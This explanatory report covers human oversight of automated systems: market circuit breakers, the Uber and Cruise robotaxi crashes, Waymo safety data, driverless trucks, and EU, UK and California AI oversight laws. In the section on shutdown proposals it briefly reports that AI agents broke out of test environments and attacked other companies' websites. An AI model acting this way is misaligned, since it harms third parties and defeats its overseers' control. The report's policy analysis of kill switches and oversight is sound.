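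Market-wide halts stop trading in all stocks. Except late in the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day. These halts took effect on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. It cannot reverse trades already made. If it works only by hand, someone still has to decide to use it, and that decision was the difficult part at Knight.

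Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered almost 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single stock. With so many prices missing, dealers struggled to work out what other funds were worth.

The safeguards arrived at different times relative to the losses.

| Safeguard | When it was introduced |
|---|---|
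| Market-wide halts | After the 1987 crash, with lower thresholds after 2010 |
| Five-second pause in futures trading | Before the 2010 crash |
| Market access rule | Proposed in January 2010 and adopted that November, so in force before Knight's loss |
| Price bands for individual stocks | From 2013, replacing simpler pauses that began after the 2010 crash |
| Kill switches required of firms in the European Union | From 2018 |

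The older market-wide trading halts did not take effect on 6 May 2010. A 10 percent fall would have stopped trading earlier in the day, but after 2:30 p.m. it took a 20 percent fall, and the market fell by less than 10 percent. Regulators had one of the right tools but had set its threshold too high for a short crash late in the day.

### Who answers for an algorithm

The market access rule also makes someone take the blame, as the attendant once did. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, but by mistake it said only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The chief executive did not notice the error and believed the controls were adequate, as did the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements.

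Knight had mostly used its reviews to check that existing controls worked, rather than to identify missing ones. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after staff left test data in a live system, and had fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the fault had already cost Knight, so the loss probably gave other firms a stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

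Since 2017, people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing trading algorithms at American brokers have also had to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The rule makes a qualified person responsible for the algorithm's design instead of each trade, because there is time to think during design.

The same approach extends to AI agents that place trades. The market access rule covers customers' orders however the customer chose them, so a broker must check an agent's orders as it would a person's. In February 2025 India's securities regulator issued rules requiring automated orders from retail investors to carry an identifying tag. Investors whose own programs send orders above a set rate must also register those programs through their broker. In December 2025 FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggested in guidance that created no new duties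 that firms consider where a person should oversee AI agents and how to restrict what the agents can do.

### Whether the market became safer

Automation let investors trade faster. After the Hybrid Market, prices became more accurate, but spreads widened. Automation also meant that one mistake could repeat millions of times before anyone understood it, and that many firms' programs could react to each other in ways no firm had planned.

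Markets also crashed when people handled the orders. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 percent in a day, with specialists at their posts on the NYSE floor. Computer programs generated some of the selling, but people carried out the trades, and investors complained that Nasdaq dealers did not answer their phones. The SEC Historical Society credits the crash with turning Nasdaq into a fully automated market, so people were replaced there partly because they had failed.

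No count of investors' losses from trading errors covers both periods, so nobody can calculate whether the harm per dollar traded rose or fell. Knight's loss and the trades cancelled in 2010 are also poor measures of harm to the public. Knight's owners bore most of its loss, and some investors who traded with the firm got better prices than they otherwise would have.

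## Cars without a driver at the wheel

By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had reported 271 million miles of driving with nobody at the wheel, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. An international treaty and several American states now allow such cars under certain conditions. Driverless trucks are newer, and unions, truckers and companies still disagree about whether each truck should have a person on board.

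### The requirement for a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that covers most of Europe and many other countries, required every moving vehicle to have a driver who was able at all times to control the vehicle or guide its animals.

Governments have relaxed the rules on human drivers in two steps. Bodyshop Magazine's *Automated driving rules change* (2016) describes the first, which took effect in March 2016. It still required a driver, but allowed the vehicle to take over driving tasks if the equipment met United Nations regulations or the driver could override it or switch it off.

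The second amendment, Article 34 bis, has been in force since July 2022. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that control a vehicle on a sustained basis, including watching the road and responding to events. A United Nations explanatory memorandum says the amendment works by "deeming" the driver requirement satisfied while such a system is in use. The system must comply with national rules, and the exemption applies only in the country that made those rules. The treaty still requires a driver, but governments have agreed to the kind of exception that a court refused to invent for Parkyns and his steam tricycle in 1881.

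The United States never joined the 1968 convention, and its states mostly made their own rules. From 2014 California required a trained test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. In April 2018 it began offering permits to test with nobody aboard. Applicants had to provide a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. Waymo received the first such permit that October.

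The new rules took effect two weeks after a test car with an attendant had killed a pedestrian in the neighbouring state of Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

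| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle that will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
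| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

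Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. If the system then calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

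The car, a Volvo, had the automatic emergency braking that Volvo sold to ordinary motorists, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, the emergency braking would probably have saved her.

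An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg too. Vasquez had a clear view of her for at least 5.6 seconds. At 44 mph, or about 65 feet per second, a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels about 97 feet before braking, and stopping on that road took about 70 feet more. Vasquez could have started to react as late as 2.6 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time.

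But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The police identified it as The Voice, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Vasquez told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes.

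This was misconduct as well as a lapse of attention, but Uber had made both more likely. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, 73 of them with Vasquez. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A second person would very likely have noticed the television show.

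Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Only the attendant was held criminally responsible. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

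Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put the second person back in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. Two years later it sold its self-driving business to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks.

### What takes the driver's place

The usual scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that drivers' attention flags because this supervision is monotonous, and that many of them trust the system too much. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

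Those conditions are the first replacement for the driver. A company limits where and how fast its cars run, and in what weather. Uber's test cars already had such limits. The route limit worked as an interlock, since the system would not start unless the car was on a mapped route. But the operator had to decide whether the rain was too heavy. Without an operator, the software or somebody in a control room has to make that decision.

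A driverless car that develops a fault or meets a situation it cannot handle is supposed to stop safely, often at the side of the road. It may also contact remote staff for help. Waymo's staff generally advise the car instead of steering it. They might confirm that a lane is closed, for example, and the car then works out how to get past. This way, split-second decisions do not depend on a video link.

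A small staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

The driver was also the person held responsible for traffic violations. For years, California police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Under a state law in effect since July 2026, they can send the company a notice of noncompliance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise provides for a company to be responsible for how an approved car drives itself.

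Governments also require companies to report crashes and can withdraw their permits. A 2023 case involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested both safeguards.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, and seriously injured her.

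Engineers had designed the car to pull over after a minor collision as a safety measure. That is usually a sensible response, but here it caused much of the harm. Noticing the unexpected is the hardest of the attendant's jobs to replace. Most drivers would have known they had just hit somebody and would have got out to look.

The reporting of the crash went badly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that when Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day, they showed video of the first impact but not the dragging. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that Cruise's staff had tried to play it all but had connection problems, and that they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and another $500,000 to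 settle a criminal case over a false report.

Suspending Cruise's permits worked much better. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The order stopped every Cruise car in California with nobody at the wheel, rather than a single driver as a licence suspension would. That was appropriate because the cars all ran similar software and might have made the same mistake.

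The DMV acted on one crash and on Cruise's lack of candour. It could not easily have relied on a crash rate, because companies must report crashes to the federal database but not how far their cars drive. The IIHS researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not say which company had the worse record.

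### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it is the only company whose record outsiders can assess. In 2025, its own researchers published a peer-reviewed study in Traffic Injury Prevention that compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer that caused an injury (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer that set off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

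A company has an interest in such results, which makes the July 2026 study by the IIHS valuable. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. People report only about half of all crashes to the police, while companies had to log even a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot. To make the reports comparable, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 22 percent of the 736 they considered across all companies.

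Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance (64 ÷ 0.32). Chance variation in the 64 crashes would put the reduction between about 59 and 75 percent. The researchers' judgement about what people report could matter more. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the reduction would be only 36 percent. It would disappear if they had wrongly excluded more than two for every one they counted.

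Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 85 percent fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that other vehicles rear-ended the automated cars 40 percent less often than they did human drivers, although a cautious robot might be expected to brake unpredictably and be hit from behind more often. The study's analysis is independent, but its mileage figures and crash reports came from companies.

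The newest figures are Waymo's own. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver. In its September 2026 update, it raised the total to 271 million and calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

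That is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic braking, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is still the right comparison if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. Extra journeys could raise the total number of injuries, as in the invented town, but if the injury rate per mile fell by 82 percent, the distance travelled would have to grow more than fivefold for that to happen.

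There have been too few deaths to show whether Waymo's fatality rate differs from the national one, because a total this small could easily be the result of chance. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even that estimate is uncertain, because Waymo's city streets differ from the national mix of roads. At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo, and in both, another vehicle ran into the Waymo.

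A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. The next month, a Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

The institute's president, David Harkey, said that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. A UN regulation of June 2026 would close part of that gap in countries that apply it. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), under the regulation automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after cars go into use.

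### Whether trucks need a person in the cab

Waymo's results provide little evidence about heavy trucks, which take longer to stop, do more harm when they hit something and spend most of their time on highways. Aurora began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, but by early 2026 its trucks had driven only about 250,000 miles without a driver. This is about a thousandth of Waymo's total, and far too little to compare rates of serious crashes.

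The cost of an attendant matters more for trucks than it did for the freight trains in Manhattan. A driver's pay and benefits make up about two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck, so a rule that keeps a person in the cab removes most of the reason to automate. Companies also argue that software doesn't get tired or need the rest breaks that the law requires for drivers. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, argues that a trained person should be there when the system fails, and that driverless trucks threaten its members' jobs.

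California's legislature twice passed bills to require a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The state banned even testing of automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the first permits, for Aurora and Kodiak, still require a safety driver behind the wheel. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive calling the new regulations "a major unlock for freight innovation".

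The Teamsters sued in August to overturn the regulations. They argue that the DMV did not properly study the economic effects or give enough weight to the risk to other road users. If they win on these grounds, the department might only have to do the studies and try again.

A company may put a person back in a driverless vehicle even when no law requires it. Within weeks of Aurora's first driverless trips in Texas, the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but said the observer would not drive and the truck did not need one.

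Another federal rule effectively required a person aboard, although it was not written as an attendance rule. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the farthest goes 200 feet behind the truck, which gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about two seconds' extra warning. A truck with nobody aboard cannot put out triangles, so Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

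The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, turned them down. Their request was broad, covering "similarly situated" companies and variants of the beacons (FMCSA, 2024). Aurora sued in January 2025. That October, under a new administration, FMCSA granted Aurora a renewable three-month waiver (FMCSA, 2025). Aurora then planned to drop its lawsuit, according to Truck Drivers US.

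A five-year exemption followed on 7 October 2026. Cruz (2026) reports in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* that other companies can use it if they notify the agency and meet the same conditions. The beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, have backup power and come on within five minutes of a stop. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and operators must report certain crashes within five days.

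The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, objected that Aurora's tests had not covered enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. Other groups pointed out that a bend, a hill or the truck's own trailer might hide the beacons. On a bend, a triangle can stand where approaching drivers will see it before they see the truck. The agency concluded that the beacons would be at least as safe, and noted that nobody would have to walk along a highway to set out triangles. The required crash reports may help test that conclusion, but few breakdowns end in a collision, so five years of reports may not be enough.

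In late 2026, whether someone had to be in the cab still depended largely on the state. In September the Department of Transportation published a strategy that includes national rules for driverless trucks and freight corridors across state lines, according to *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). In October federal regulators proposed removing requirements for manual controls that driverless vehicles don't need. The proposal would also allow special lights to show other road users that a vehicle is driving itself, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

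## Laws that keep a person over AI, and the charge that they are red flag laws

Few laws require a person to approve everything an AI system does. The main AI oversight laws in the European Union, Britain and California require a person's approval only for a small class of decisions, such as firing a worker. Otherwise, they mostly require that somebody be able to stop the system, or that the people affected be able to have a decision reviewed. Critics who compare such laws to the red flag law object mainly to the approval rules.

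### Approval, intervention and review

| Rule | Before the action | While the system runs | After the action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people confirm a biometric match | An overseer can monitor, override and stop the system | The overseer can reverse an output | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A person takes part in any significant decision, with exceptions | Nothing | In most excepted cases, the person affected can contest the decision | In force |
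| UK replacement for Article 22 | A person takes part if the decision uses sensitive data, with exceptions | Nothing | The person affected can contest the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | A person corroborates some decisions to fire or discipline | Nothing | The worker can ask what data the system used | Law, but applies only from July 2027 |
| California emergency shutdown | Nothing | The developer can shut the system down | Nothing | Proposed |

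### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that sorts job applications would count as high-risk, but one that books flights normally would not.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to, among other things, understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

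None of this obliges the overseer to approve what the system does, so a system with a human on the loop can comply.

Article 14's only approval rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm, because a false match by one of these authorities could get somebody arrested or deported.

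*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, arguing that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers although the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The duty will also be hard to enforce. An inspector can test a stop button, but can't easily check whether an overseer is still sceptical at the end of a long shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is an early attempt to work out what such an inspection would involve.

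Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Lawmakers said they delayed it because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies without complying with Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change, since many companies update their software every few weeks.

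The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Under the Act, the overseers of high-risk systems are still expected to have the training and authority for the job.

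### Automated decisions in the EU and Britain

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or the automated decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

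A company might try to escape the ban by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft by the member states dropped the proposal. The business association EACCNY noted that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules would stay in force until the institutions agreed on a final text.

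Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22, replacing it through section 80 (*Automated decision-making*) of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules apply to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender can now let a program refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application, as long as the applicant can contest the refusal and get a person to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain restricted.

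In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the change would take away people's right not to have computers alone make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. Where no sensitive data is involved, the new law replaces a human check before the decision with one afterwards, which people get only if they ask for it.

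These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London local government body and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review is therefore a safeguard that also determines whether the stricter rules apply. A council that adds a reviewer to its housing decisions may take them outside those rules. If the reviewer then approves everything without reading it, applicants could lose the right to contest the decision under these rules and get nothing in return, unless they can prove that the review was a sham. LOTI therefore insists that a review be more than a formality.

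Ministers can influence where that line falls. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let the government declare by regulation that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. It could use this power to rule out token reviews or to accept them.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to notification requirements that would have applied to "even the most innocuous tools".

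The Act forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also requires employers who rely "primarily" on a system to have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person finds it wrong or misleading, or can't corroborate it.

Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing a worker for packing too slowly. A manager who reads the supervisor's notes might learn that the worker's scanner was broken for a week. But the Act also lets the manager corroborate the recommendation with the data the program used, and the scanner's log would show the same slow packing. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that the reviewer will need to look at personnel files, peer reviews, witness interviews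 and more. That would be a much better check, but the Act lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

An employer could also avoid the duty by claiming that the program was only one of several factors. The Act makes this riskier by shifting the burden of proof. Once the state shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used an automated system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

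A fired worker must receive written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it. The notice must name a human contact, and the worker can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. But the Act does not require the employer to reconsider the decision.

The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed workers' right to sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation", the ride-hailing and delivery companies' term for cutting a driver off from their app, out of the main provisions. With these changes, the bill probably does not cover drivers who work as independent contractors. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is unlikely to worry a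 large employer much, although the state can seek other remedies.

### Shutdown proposals and promises of human control

California also considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful AI models, defined as those that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, since a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The law that California passed instead, SB 53, requires developers to publish information about safety but does not require them to be able to shut down their models. EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* describes it as a "pared down" version of SB 1047.

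Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' websites. He told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the state could require a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). He also asked for proposals on outside safety evaluators and on reporting incidents in which developers lose control of a system. The recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature, but the order itself did not require any developer to install a switch.

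A law requiring a kill switch lets an agent act without approval until somebody stops it. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their trading system but had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Such a law would therefore need to cover who decides to use the switch and on what evidence, as well as whether the switch works.

Microsoft has proposed a similar principle for its own models. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code would make it easier for a person to stop a model but would not ensure that anyone is paying attention. It is voluntary, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published the draft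 in September 2026. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. The call creates no legal duty. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

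Less than ten months before Burnham's call, Britain had made it easier for computers to make decisions about people without human involvement. The two positions are compatible, because a government can worry about losing control of very capable AI and still let a program refuse a loan. "Human control" can mean very different things, so a country that signed the compact might still have few rules requiring human approval.

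### The red flag charge

In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer (2026) makes the most direct comparison with the 1865 Act. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, accepts that AI needs oversight but objects to requiring a person to review each decision before it takes effect. He argues that AI's main strength is speed, and that such reviews hold the system to human pace, just as the walker held engines to walking pace.

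Palmer finds four common requirements in demands for human review. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, understand the system, and look at the evidence instead of deferring to the machine. Palmer would drop only the timing requirement. He would apply the other three to the organisation's oversight as a whole, and give people a quick way to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

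He also concedes that AI can repeat one error on a huge scale. To prevent this, he prefers testing before release, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a malfunctioning system. A different AI model could check the system's work, and people could review some of its outputs, with fewer checks as the system proves reliable.

The timing of review affects how many people it requires. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that decides 10,000 claims a day, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every claim would take about 1,670 hours a day, or roughly 240 people working seven hours each. Reviewing only the 2 percent of decisions that claimants contested would take about 29 people, even with a full hour spent on each.

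The cheaper arrangement misses people who were wrongly refused but did not know they could object or were too ill to. Those who do object go without money while they wait. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection regulators, made a related point in a 2025 resolution that Palmer criticises. It said that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after feeling the effects of a decision.

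This disagreement depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. An office can pay a delayed benefit with interest, but a worker who loses a home after a mistaken dismissal may never recover what they lost. Palmer allows for this, since he thinks the right control for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual is a person who can hear that individual out and change the result.

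That exception covers much of what the laws above require people to approve. Palmer acknowledges that the formal requirements are narrow, but says that in practice the expectation of a human checkpoint spreads into procurement standards, company policies and official guidance. This is plausible, since a cautious manager may find it safer to add a reviewer than to explain why there wasn't one. But Palmer gives no figures on how often this happens. If it is common, clearer guidance might solve the problem without changing the law.

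Keith Lindsey's student note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses the comparison differently, to criticize SB 1047, which did not require a person to check a model's decisions. Lindsey treats as a red flag law any early rule that does more harm than it prevents because lawmakers did not understand where the technology was going. Lindsey warns that the bill's heavy fines and rigid definitions might have slowed AI development or driven it abroad.

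This version of the charge is weaker because Lindsey does not prove the claim that the 1865 Act made Britain lose its lead in cars. The note also criticises SB 1047 as too weak. The bill applied only to models above its cost and computing thresholds, so it would have missed DeepSeek R1, a capable Chinese model that used about 3 percent of the computing threshold. Lindsey compares this gap to the American food and drug law of 1906, which left cosmetics unregulated although they could be just as poisonous.

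These criticisms are compatible, since a law can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. But they make the note a poor source for arguing against regulating AI. Lindsey wants regulators with technical expertise, regular revision of the rules and independent oversight. One of the note's models is the American practice of stationing government inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, which itself keeps a person beside a dangerous machine.

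### A red flag that identifies the machine

The computer scientist Toby Walsh used the same history to argue for a new rule. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), he proposed that autonomous systems be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and that they identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

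Walsh's rule warns people, as the walker did, but does not slow the machine down. A program can disclose in a fraction of a second that it is a program, however many conversations it is having, so Palmer's objection does not apply to the rule.

The EU now has a similar law. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, in force since August 2026, providers must design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents among the systems covered. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to agents that might deal with a person while doing another task, such as making an appointment or negotiating a purchase. The special lights that American regulators proposed in October 2026 for self-driving cars would similarly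 let people know when a car is driving itself.

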